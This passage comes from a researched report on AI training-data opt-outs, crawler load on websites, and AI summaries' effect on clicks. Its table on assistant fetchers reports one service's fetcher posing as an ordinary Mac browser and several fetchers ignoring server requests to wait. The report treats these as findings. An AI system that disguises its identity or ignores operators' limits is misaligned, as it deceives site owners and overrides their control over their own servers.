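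Refusals are also more common on sites with a lot of text. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of three training corpora that found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample. A developer that honours opt-outs from a small share of websites can therefore lose a large share of its training text.

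All these figures count only robots.txt. Many sites also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of use, and honouring those terms would put about 45 percent of C4, Google's dataset built from Common Crawl, off limits, compared with 5 percent for robots.txt alone. Fan and colleagues tested a loss of 8 percent, and of roughly 12 percent once they removed the news sites, so their experiment provides very little evidence about the effect of losing 45 percent.

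The gap will also become harder to measure. CCBot stays off sites that block it, so their newer pages never enter Common Crawl's archive, and even an unfiltered corpus will lack them. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the archive could therefore perform equally well because both have missed the same pages. To measure the full loss, researchers would need a comparison model trained on the blocked text, and only companies that have licences or run crawlers that ignore the rules are likely to have much of it.

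### What Apertus lost

Apertus, a family of fully open Swiss models, applied the same kind of filter on a much larger scale. Its two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). About 40 percent of the text was not in English.

The developers ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to two large Common Crawl datasets. They took the top million English domains and the top million others, and fetched every robots.txt file they could reach in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers then, they removed its pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed roughly 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the rest, a difference that may exist because fewer non-English sites block AI crawlers.

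If the team couldn't find a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site's text as usable. A site that has closed down therefore can't opt out, and a very small site probably can't either once CCBot has collected its pages. If the gardener's site ranked below the top million, the team would never have looked at its robots.txt file, and an old copy of the rose guide would have stayed in the corpus.

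Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models before any of them were trained further as chatbots. In the table below, the first two scores are averages over several tests, many of them multilingual. MMLU is a single English test of school and professional knowledge.

| Model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
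| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus model is about as good as its rivals, apart from Qwen's large lead on MMLU. The larger one is clearly behind on facts, and even OLMo 2, a fully open model less than half its size, scores higher. Apertus's MMLU score rose 3.6 points from the small model to the large one, compared with 12.5 for Llama and 11.4 for Qwen.

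One would expect this pattern if missing pages hurt large models more, but Apertus differed from its rivals in many other ways. Far more of its training was in languages other than English. Its developers also filtered out toxic text and personal information, and used a training method that skips some tokens so that the model can't memorise passages. Without a matching Apertus model trained on unfiltered text, nobody can separate the effect of the opt-outs from the effects of these other differences.

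A later version of Apertus makes the opt-outs look less important. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the small model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion more, still applying the retroactive opt-out rule. They also doubled the large model's peak learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the weights, after tests suggested the original was too low. They report that Apertus has mostly closed the gap with other open models in language understanding and factual knowledge, though its scores on multilingual tests fell slightly. If better training and newer datasets could recover that much without any opted-out pages, the lack of those pages probably wasn't the main reason the first version was behind.

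Apertus 1.5 was also trained on images, including some from MINT-1T, a dataset that combines web text with pictures. Xu and colleagues lost about 2 percent of MINT-1T when they removed the domains known to have opted out. They would have lost about 96 percent if they had kept only domains whose robots.txt files were already in their database. The measured loss is small partly because developers in these projects exclude only the owners who have objected. It would be far larger if they had to check every site first.

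### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Some developers use only text that is in the public domain or whose owners have given permission in advance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) collects text that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose, so it excludes text under licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. Its 30 sources include research papers, government documents, old books, open-source code and Wikipedia.

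| Corpus | Size | Languages and content |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes, or 1.8 after filtering | English; papers, code, patents, forums, books and wikis |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Many languages; less English than Common Pile |
| KL3M | 1.35 trillion tokens | English; almost entirely government documents |
| Open License Corpus | 228 billion tokens | English; law, science, books, news and conversation |
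| German Commons | 154 billion tokens | German; sources other than web crawls |

After filtering, Common Pile holds roughly 460 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Olmo 3's pool. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, both called Comma. It repeated many sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens for the first model, and went through some as many as 16 times to reach 2 trillion for the second. The researchers acknowledge that this much repetition probably held the second model back.

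The first Comma model scored higher than earlier models of the same size and training budget, such as the original Llama, on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on code and academic knowledge. The second was competitive with Llama 2 and the first OLMo. These earlier models date from 2023 and early 2024, and Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. The results show that a developer can build a useful small model without unlicensed text. It is unclear whether anyone could build a leading model this way, because there may not be enough licensed text.

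In a separate experiment comparing the corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat those trained on Common Corpus, KL3M and the Open License Corpus on every test. The tests were all in English, which put Common Corpus at a disadvantage because its text is in many languages. Compared with the model trained on FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the Common Pile model did better on academic tests but worse on most others. Its weakest results were on tests of everyday common sense, such as HellaSwag, in which a model predicts how an ordinary situation is likely to continue.

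Other research has linked HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, and Common Pile has little of these. The rose guide is the sort of page it lacks. Even if the gardener is happy for people to share the guide, the Common Pile team has to leave it out unless the site carries an open licence, whereas an opt-out system would keep it.

Even an openly licensed corpus can depend on crawling. To build one, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with Creative Commons licences. They checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand because a licence on a page may cover only a photograph. The Creative Commons pages make up almost 9 percent of the training mix.

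Licences and opt-outs can also conflict over the same text. Fan and colleagues removed Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, because of its robots.txt rules. But it supplied 13 percent of Comma's training mix, because its users' posts carry an open licence and the Common Pile team downloaded them in bulk from the Internet Archive. A developer that wanted to respect both the licence and the site's wishes about AI would have to decide which should take priority.

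#### Gaps in news, specialist subjects and other languages

Common Pile has almost no journalism. Its news comes from 20 outlets, among them Global Voices and SciDev.Net, and makes up 0.038 percent of Comma's training mix even after being repeated six times. Most of its books were published before 1929, because the team relied largely on books whose American copyright had expired when it collected them in 2024. About half the corpus dates from 2020 or later, but a model trained on it would still know little about current events, and would fall further behind unless more news outlets adopted open licences.

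Coverage of specialist subjects depends on how each field publishes. Common Pile's largest collection of research papers includes 2.4 million in medicine and about 31,000 in law, though court decisions add a great deal of legal text. Common Pile also includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, a public archive run by the US National Institutes of Health. For developers who honour opt-outs, these medical papers might make up for part of the medical loss that Fan and colleagues measured, although research papers are no direct substitute for WebMD's advice to patients.

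Languages other than English have much less openly licensed text. *The German Commons* (2025) gathers 154 billion tokens of it in German, one of the best-supplied languages after English. The training pool for Soofi S, the German and English model, held roughly ten times as much German text, counting repeats. A project for a smaller language could hardly manage with openly licensed text alone. OpenEuroLLM already has to fill gaps in its data with machine translation, even though it can use Common Crawl.

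### Who refuses and who doesn't

Which websites refuse may matter more than how much text a model loses. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that judges the accuracy and political leaning of news sources. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones and 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites completely barred at least one AI crawler. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23 percent in September 2023.

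In May 2025, 48 percent of the reputable sites barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3 percent of the misinformation sites. A developer that depends on Common Crawl and honours robots.txt would therefore lose access to about half of the reputable sites and almost none of the misinformation sites.

The difference is smaller when sites block crawlers at the server. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites blocked them. With another Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 percent. Some misinformation sites are therefore less open than their robots.txt files suggest. The test didn't cover CCBot, so it doesn't show how much of this blocking affects the archive.

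*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found a similar pattern, but it used the same ratings, so it isn't fully independent evidence. It reports that 55.4 percent of outlets rated high for accuracy blocked GPTBot, against 3.7 percent of those rated low. It also found that text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 percent of FineWeb's tokens in a 2020 release to 0.26 percent in a 2025 release, while the share from websites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent.

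The researchers don't claim that blocking caused these changes, and CCBot may simply have visited different sites in 2025. Elsewhere the paper compares the years before and after 2023 and reports much larger increases in partisan text, of 54.6 percent on the left and 43.5 percent on the right. It classed a website as partisan if mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared its links on Twitter, which isn't a direct measure of accuracy. The word pairs that distinguish the left-leaning text include "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale", so the category seems to contain universities and research news. Many of the words typical of the right-leaning text are religious. More of such text would change a model's training data, but it wouldn't necessarily mean more misinformation.

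The quality of the web text also did not fall by the one general measure the researchers tried. They scored samples from every FineWeb release since 2015 with the classifier that selects educational pages, and the share that passed rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. But a confidently written article full of errors might still pass.

Neither study trained a model, so the harm to models is inferred from which websites opt out. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, in which 28 percent of answers from 11 leading chatbots contained false information. But the auditors chose questions about known false claims, and their result can't show whether the errors came from training data, live searches or the way a model handles a misleading question.

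The closest thing to a direct test is the experiment by Fan and colleagues that removed news publishers from the training data and kept most of the rest of the web. There was no loss on political facts, though the models were small and copies of the news remained in the data. The filtered model's weakness against altered claims is the one result that suggests honouring opt-outs could make a model easier to fool. A better experiment would train larger models on matched corpora, one with the reputable outlets and one without, keep the misinformation sites in both, and test how often each model repeats false claims.

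*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* suggests that developers adjust their sampling to restore the balance that opt-outs upset, much as Olmo 3's team already repeats its best pages. Developers could also drop sites with a record of publishing falsehoods, if they trusted someone to make the list. Either step would reduce the skew, but repeating older articles can't replace what a newspaper has published since it blocked crawlers.

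## What crawling costs site operators

Many site owners block crawlers to keep their servers running, whatever they think of AI training. The load from a crawl depends on the number of requests and how much work the server does for each one. Crawlers tend to request the pages that take the most work.

### Why a crawler's request costs more than a reader's

Busy sites keep copies of popular pages in caches, which are fast stores, often in data centres near readers. If thousands of people open the same news story, the main server builds the page once and the caches deliver copies of it. A request for a page that the cache doesn't hold, known as a cache miss, goes back to the main server. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, Cloudflare's Wildani and Ahmad compare a miss to a library borrowing a book from another library.

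Crawling can also slow a site for readers. Readers mostly want the same few pages, while a crawler works through the whole site, including many pages that nobody has opened for months. A full cache has to drop a page for each one it adds, usually the one that has gone longest without a request. A crawler that reads thousands of obscure pages can push out pages that readers are about to open, and the main server then has to supply those as well as the obscure ones.

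The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, has published the best-known figures. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots made about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, the requests that reach the core data centres. A bot's page view was therefore more than three times as likely as a person's to be expensive. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may not cover exactly the same sites.

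Bandwidth is a separate cost. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images, videos and other media grew by 50 percent, and Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the growth to programs that copy openly licensed images for AI models. When the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 election debate. Network traffic doubled, and some of the Wikimedia Foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, so pages loaded slowly for some readers. Steady bot traffic had already used some of the spare capacity the Foundation keeps for such surges.

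Newer Wikimedia figures are scarce. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a July 2025 slide deck by Petrillo and Müller, repeats the same percentages but describes the 50 percent as growth in bandwidth generally. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation later reclassified much of an apparent surge in readers in May and June 2025 as bots built to look human. Figures like the 35 percent may therefore be too low, because undetected bots are counted as people.

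*Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of AI traffic on caches with a prototype modelled on Wikimedia's network. Even modest AI traffic made the caches much less efficient. According to a summary in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), the miss rate doubled when AI traffic reached 25 percent of requests and tripled at 100 percent. If a site's caches normally miss one request in 20, doubling the miss rate would send one in 10 to the main server, twice as many for the same traffic.

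Cloudflare saw a smaller effect in real traffic. Wildani and Ahmad compared the cache hit rate of one Cloudflare machine with and without the AI crawlers that Cloudflare could identify. They found that the crawlers clearly lowered the hit rate, but they call the drop "still relatively limited". Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had little reason to understate the problem.

Some of the harm to readers looks fixable. In early experiments by Cloudflare and ETH Zurich, changing the rules for which pages a cache drops let people's requests hit the cache as often as they would without AI traffic. But the main server still has to build the rare pages that crawlers request, so a better cache helps readers more than it helps whoever pays for that server.

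### More than a billion pages from one code history

The clearest account of this work comes from kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. Linux developers use git, which records every change to the code as a "commit", and the site's server can build a web page for any commit on request. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, puts the main history at about 1.48 million commits. The site also hosts about 922 forks, versions that developers have split off to work on separately.

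The forks share almost all their history, so they take up little extra storage. But each one gives every commit another web address, which makes about 1.36 billion pages (1.48 million times 922), nearly all duplicates. The site can also produce patches and comparisons between any two commits, which adds far more possible addresses. A developer can get the whole history by cloning the repository with a single command, without the server building any of these pages.

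Scrapers request the pages anyway. The site receives about 6 million requests for commits a day. About two-thirds fail a proof-of-work check, a small computing task that a visitor's browser must finish before it can enter the site. The other 2 million or so get through. At that rate, fetching all the duplicate pages once would take nearly two years. Ryabitsev estimates, using what he calls generous assumptions, that only about 2 percent of the traffic is legitimate.

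Rendering commits for scrapers keeps 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores constantly busy, or 16 to 18 percent of its capacity, which Ryabitsev rounds to 20. This is more than the site uses for all legitimate access, including clones. Each request that gets through takes an average of roughly two-thirds of a second of one core's time.

kernel.org still responds quickly most of the time. Scrapers aren't usually what takes it down, according to Ryabitsev. The usual cause is badly designed software-testing systems that copy a repository from 20 machines at once. The scrapers' cost is mainly the capacity they occupy, though they arrive in waves, so the load at some moments is well above the average.

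Few sites can generate as many pages as kernel.org. The gardener's rose guide is one stored page and costs almost nothing to send. But a small site can have a problem like kernel.org's if its search tool or event calendar links to ever more pages, because a crawler may follow every link.

### Libraries, museums and small databases

Library catalogues and research archives are vulnerable for the same reason, since a page of search results often has to be built from a database. *Infoscience facing AI bots* (2026) reports that Infoscience, the research archive of the Swiss university EPFL, received nearly 8 million automated requests a day between 23 and 27 November 2026. These requests used 80 percent of the archive's computing capacity.

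The bots also generated 200 gigabytes of outgoing traffic. Even if that is a daily figure, it comes to only about 25 kilobytes a request, so the shortage was more of computing power than of bandwidth. EPFL compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site to knock it offline, although it believes the bots were only meant to collect data.

Other research services report similar trouble. CERN's *Upcoming CDS infrastructure changes* (2025) reports that the physics laboratory's document server had been "unreachable far too often". Adding capacity is no longer enough for Zenodo, a research archive that CERN runs, according to *Zenodo performance* (Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge, 2026). Bots account for only part of Zenodo's slowdown, because demand from people and ordinary services has also grown. In late 2025, a platform for museum collections had its least stable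 week in about four years, according to museum-digital's *Updates, AI scrapers, and Resilience* (2025). *University libraries are being swarmed by AI bots* (Maimann, November 2026) describes bots slowing or crashing academic library sites.

Two surveys suggest the problem is common, though both probably overstate it. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) surveyed members of COAR, an international association of research repositories. EPFL notes that bots had affected more than 90 percent of the repositories, based on 66 responses. People with a bot problem were more likely to answer, and "affected" can mean anything from extra traffic to an outage.

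Weinberg, in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots had disrupted the sites of many, but not all, of the museums, libraries and archives in a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of Exeter University and New York University's law school. The survey covered 43 institutions, according to Maiberg's *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums*. Most of them didn't notice the bots until their sites had trouble, and their visitor statistics weren't set up to count bots. Some institutions that reported no disruption may therefore have had many bots without knowing it.

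A small site can slow down with far fewer than a million requests. Hoetzlein (2025) studied the Community Science Institute, a nonprofit that publishes water-quality data for New York State, in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*. The site received about 150,000 page requests in 20 days, or one every 12 seconds on average, and he estimates that 80 to 95 percent came from bots. Most servers could handle that average, so the slowdown people noticed probably came from bursts of requests or from pages that took the server a lot of work to generate.

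Sites with large databases can get heavy traffic even if they have few readers. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a charitable-donor database that has 1.5 million pages and is run by one person. It once received 3.6 million requests in a day, and in the week when its owner published these figures, bots loaded 214 pages for each one that a person opened. The owner blocked Amazon's AI search crawler, which alone had been reading 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the whole site in under two weeks.

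### What server logs can and cannot show

A server log normally records the network address behind each request, the page requested, the time, and the name the visitor's software reports. An operator can use it to count requests and estimate the load they put on the server. But the log doesn't record what happened to a page afterwards, so the operator can't tell from it whether the text went into a training corpus, a search index or a dataset for sale.

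A bot's name is often little help in blocking it, because a bot can give any name. At first the bots at kernel.org identified themselves, so Ryabitsev could block them. Later they were disguised as ordinary browsers, and he blocked their addresses, then whole networks belonging to hosting companies. The requests now come from millions of home and mobile connections, each used for only four or five requests. Ryabitsev blames businesses that route other people's traffic through apps on devices such as smart televisions. Requests routed this way carry a household's address and don't identify the customer who wanted the page.

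Ryabitsev believes the customers are training AI models, because Linux's history is a large, orderly record that people wrote before AI-generated text existed. That guess is reasonable but doesn't identify them. He also suspects that many are new companies building custom models. If so, part of the burden comes from small developers, the group that supporters of open crawling want to help.

Chen and colleagues found a way to trace page requests made by AI assistants to the service behind them. They set up their own websites, put a unique tag in each page's address and asked several AI services about the pages. Any request with the tag had to come from the service they had asked.

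| Behaviour of the service's fetcher | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name it gives | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary Mac browser |
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests in an endless redirect | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |
| Asks for robots.txt | No | Yes | None that could be traced |
| Waits when the server asks it to | No | No | No |

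Without the tags, an operator would have mistaken xAI's requests for visits from many people using Macs. The requests came from more than a thousand networks, and in a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. Some of the disguised traffic that operators attribute to training may therefore come from assistants answering questions. Few people ask a chatbot about old changes in abandoned forks, so assistants probably don't cause most of kernel.org's load.

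Other bots have nothing to do with AI training. *Bots Attacking & Scraping Library Catalogs* (Stroshane, 2026), a post for the American Library Association, describes bots that search school catalogues for hundreds of authors' full names in quick succession. The post reproduces a page on which Take Back the Classroom, a campaign against school library books it considers inappropriate, says it searches catalogues across the United States. A list of authors' names fits that purpose better than it fits collecting training text, although Stroshane doesn't identify who ran any particular search. The searches distort the statistics that librarians use to decide which books to buy.

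Bots were also damaging caches before the AI boom. In *Beyond Bot Labels*, Kim, Seo and Jeong (2026) replayed 12.7 million requests that a Polish online shop received in 2019 and 2020. Whenever a shopper requested a page that the cache had dropped, they blamed the visit that had pushed it out. The worst 1 percent of visits caused 48.8 percent of the damage, and about half of that came from visits that didn't identify themselves as bots. Those could have been disguised bots or unusually busy shoppers, so counting only self-identified bots would have missed either many bots or much of the harm that people caused.

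Hoetzlein infers that AI crawlers cause most of the water-quality site's traffic, mainly because visitors around the world request data that matters only in New York. His software recognises mechanical patterns, such as visits that continue around the clock, but he acknowledges that it can't tell whether a bot is collecting pages for search, a database or AI training.

Cloudflare's breakdown of crawling into training, search and mixed use omits bots that pass for browsers. Operators also cannot tell how much of the load comes from open-weight developers and how much from closed ones. They can most easily rule out CCBot, because they can check its addresses. Disguised requests from home connections do not come from CCBot, but the company behind them might still release an open-weight model.

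### Whether shared copies reduce the load

A shared archive reduces the load on websites only when it replaces a crawl that would otherwise have happened. OpenEuroLLM could not have paid for its own crawl, so its use of Common Crawl does not reduce that load. OpenAI and Google send their own crawlers even though the archive exists.

Operators have found that offering a free copy doesn't stop scraping. Bots scrape kernel.org even though anyone can clone its repositories, and they scrape the water-quality site even though it provides bulk download tools. Mueller wrote in the discussion below her article that bots also scrape Wikimedia content that companies could get from its free bulk files or paid service.

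Wikimedia's images are an exception. One commenter, a Wikipedia editor, pointed out that the Foundation had not published a bulk copy of its media files for more than a decade. A developer who wanted all of them had no better option than to download them one at a time. The 50 percent growth in media bandwidth is therefore weak evidence that scrapers ignore bulk copies.

Mueller attributes the rest to companies wanting one tool that works on every site, not a special method for Wikimedia. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams in a large company may collect the same data without knowing about one another. Common Crawl addresses the first problem better than any single site can, because it puts pages from millions of sites in one format. Scrapers that ignore a kernel.org clone might therefore still use a general archive.

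But a general archive can't replace much of the crawling that causes trouble. Common Crawl samples each site's pages about once a month, so it wouldn't be enough for a developer who wanted every Linux commit, every Wikimedia image or this morning's news. AI assistants also need current pages when they fetch from the web, and an archive has only old ones.

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question. OpenAI keeps its copy for about half an hour, and the other two can keep theirs for a day or more. Reuse spares the site repeat requests, but a correction can take a day to reach users, and the owner can't count how many answers used the page. Competing companies don't share these copies, so several of them may fetch the same page on the same day.

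Research archives are considering something similar on a larger scale. OpenAIRE's *Addressing the impact of AI bots on repositories* describes a working group looking at trusted hubs that would give AI systems one place to collect papers, instead of having them visit thousands of repositories. The unused clones at kernel.org suggest that developers would use the hubs only if they found them easier than scraping.

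Zenodo may provide a better test, because it is building bulk downloads of its catalogue data. A drop in automated traffic after the release would be evidence that shared copies help, but Zenodo is also tightening its request limits and testing new barriers, so it would be hard to attribute the drop to the downloads alone. Common Crawl probably prevents some crawling and adds little of its own, but there is no good evidence so far that it has noticeably reduced the load on the sites that struggle most.

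### What defences cost readers

Ryabitsev's main defence is Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser do a proof-of-work task. The browser combines a secret value with its own address and keeps changing one part until the standard function SHA-256 gives a result that starts with a set number of zeroes. Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so four zeroes take about 65,000 guesses on average and five take about a million. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

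A proof-of-work task requiring four leading zeroes stopped the bots at kernel.org for a few months, until they began solving it. Raising the requirement to five zeroes worked for a few more months, but a third of requests now get past that too. The harder task also takes a phone several seconds and makes it uncomfortably warm. Because the task takes at least as long on a reader's device as on a scraper's powerful computers, making it harder drives away people as well as bots.

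Image puzzles and other CAPTCHAs may also turn away human readers. Visitors to PatronView solve only 0.24 percent of the CAPTCHAs it presents. The site's owner concludes that the bots don't try, but human readers may have given up on some of them.

Blocking addresses also affects innocent people. Staff at the University of North Carolina's library banned nearly two million addresses in a few days, according to the library's *Library IT vs. the AI bots*, but the bots' searches resumed and the university had to install a new firewall. The Fedora Linux project blocked entire countries. When bots use home connections, a ban can shut out the household whose television relayed the request. Readers outside EPFL's network who try to open a paper may see an error saying they have made too many requests. They can search for the paper again from the homepage or email the library for a copy.

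Some operators remove features instead. Ryabitsev is turning off features that produce large numbers of pages, so people without accounts will lose some of what kernel.org offered. Stroshane suggests that libraries under attack consider closing their catalogues to guests as a last resort, but warns that this makes them less transparent. Web archives can also lose access when sites add these barriers.

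Hurried changes to cope with bots can do more harm than the bots. In May 2026 Zenodo's engineers made a mistake while changing its caching to handle heavy automated traffic, and for two days the cache sometimes gave one user's logged-in session to another. Zenodo reports that this affected about 3,000 accounts and may have exposed the email addresses of roughly 2,200 people. One person accidentally published a record in someone else's name.

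Goldenberg-Hart reports in *Dealing with AI Bots* that COAR reviewed the available defences and found no "silver bullet". A more careful approach would act on the damage visitors do, regardless of who they claim to be. Kim and colleagues simulated this by sending the most harmful visits straight to the main server, so that they couldn't push other pages out of the cache. Shoppers kept 93 percent of the benefit of selecting visits by bots' names, and the method affected one forty-seventh as many visits. It scored visits after they had ended, though, so an operator would need a version that works while the crawler is still on the site. The main server would also still have to answer every request.

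## Whether scraping takes readers and income from websites

Scraping takes readers and income from a website only if someone copies its pages, an AI product uses the copies, people who would otherwise have opened the pages don't, and the owner loses money or contributors lose interest as a result. Nobody disputes the copying, but the later steps are harder to establish. Server logs record visits from crawlers but not the visits people would otherwise have made. The evidence also depends on which AI product is involved.

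### How an answer replaces a visit

Someone asking when to prune a climbing rose may get the answer from a chatbot's weights, from an assistant that opens a gardener's online guide, or from an AI Overview, a generated answer that Google puts above the ordinary links on many results pages. Only the first depends on the developer having trained the model on the guide.

AI Overviews draw more on supporting web pages than on what a model learned in training, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google reads those pages with its search crawler, so blocking GPTBot and CCBot does not keep a page out of AI Overviews.

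If the gardener had never published the guide, the chatbot or the AI Overview could probably have given the same advice from another site. AI products may therefore take many visits from gardening sites as a group, even if the gardener would win few visits back by refusing to let them use the guide.

### What the crawl-to-refer ratio measures

The crawl-to-refer ratio is the number of pages a platform's crawlers request for each visitor the platform sends to a site. Belson and Rhea's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* explains how Cloudflare calculates it. Cloudflare divides the number of web pages that the platform's bots request across Cloudflare's network by the number of page requests whose Referer header names that platform. Browsers use this header to report where the visitor clicked a link.

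Conventional search engines make roughly five crawler requests for each visit they send to a website, so a million requests bring about 200,000 visits. At Anthropic's ratio in July 2026, which was close to 2,000 to one, a million requests bring about 500. SEOmator, a vendor of search-marketing tools, compiled the latest figures from Cloudflare's monthly data in its *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026).

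| Platform | January 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | Visits per million requests, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 263,000 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 484 | 2,070 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 782 | 1,280 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 4,049 | 250 |

These ratios change so quickly that a single figure soon goes out of date. Anthropic's fell by 99 percent in nine months as Claude began sending more people to its sources, while Perplexity's rose 36-fold because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. Google's ranged from about 3 to 30 during 2025, according to Search Engine Land. Even within a month, the ratio depends on which dates are counted. TechnologyChecker (2026) puts Anthropic's ratio for May 2026 at 11,122, using the same Cloudflare source but its own range of dates.

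Missing referrals can also inflate the ratio. When someone taps a link in the Claude app, the site receives no Referer header, so Cloudflare doesn't count the visit. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that this may overstate the ratios by an unknown amount. The error can be large, as OpenAI's October figure shows. ChatGPT tags the links it shows, so SEOmator could count visits to its own site by tag as well as by header. In mid-September about half of the tagged visits also carried the header, and by mid-October almost none did. Tagged visits rose by 48 percent between the two months, yet OpenAI's weekly ratio on Cloudflare's network went from 361 to 1,995.

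Cloudflare has a commercial interest here too, since Belson and Rhea's article ends by recommending the company's tools for blocking and charging bots. Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it could not confirm Cloudflare's numbers and that its new search feature was sending websites rapidly growing traffic.

The ratio also doesn't measure lost readers. It combines training crawls, which never bring visitors, with search crawls and assistant fetches. A site such as kernel.org, where scrapers mostly fetch duplicates, could have a very high ratio and lose almost no visits. Sites can also lose visits while the ratio stays nearly the same. Google's ratio barely moved in 2026, but experiments show that its AI Overviews take a large share of the clicks on the searches where they appear.

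A site owner would learn more by comparing assistant fetches with the visits that follow them. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) made this comparison in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* for Glasp, a site of YouTube summaries where they both work. Over four weeks, pages with a full article received about 2.4 times as many visits from AI assistants as pages without one. The site chose which pages got articles partly by demand, so the articles may not have caused the difference. The researchers also withheld the counts, so readers can't calculate how many fetches it took to produce one visit.

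Chatbots still send sites only a tiny part of their traffic. In October 2026 Google supplied 91 percent of the referrals that Cloudflare counted, Claude 0.40 percent and ChatGPT 0.17 percent, though the missing headers make ChatGPT's share too low. These shares count only people who clicked through, so they don't show how many were satisfied with the chatbot's answer. Most sites get their search visitors from Google, so changes to its results page can affect that traffic directly.

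### What AI summaries do to clicks

The best-known figures on AI summaries come from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches. About 18 percent of these (12,593) produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

| What people did | Results page with an AI summary | Results page without one |
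|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

TechSpot presents Pew's findings as proof that summaries take clicks away from websites, but Pew doesn't claim that summaries are the cause. Google decides which searches get a summary, and it may choose simple questions that people would have settled without a click. Chowdhury notes that Pew checked for summaries by rerunning the recorded searches later, so its data doesn't capture what each person saw.

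*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and for features of a search that make a summary more likely. Summaries were still associated with fewer clicks and more abandoned sessions, but the model can adjust only for features the researchers thought to include.

An experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning who sees the summaries. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited US desktop Chrome users, 1,065 of them according to PPC Land. A browser extension recorded their ordinary searches for two weeks. Some participants saw Google's results with AI Overviews, and others saw the same results without them.

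When Google showed an AI overview, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8 percent, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5 percent. People who saw the overviews were no more satisfied with their searches. Clicks on advertisements in the results stayed about the same.

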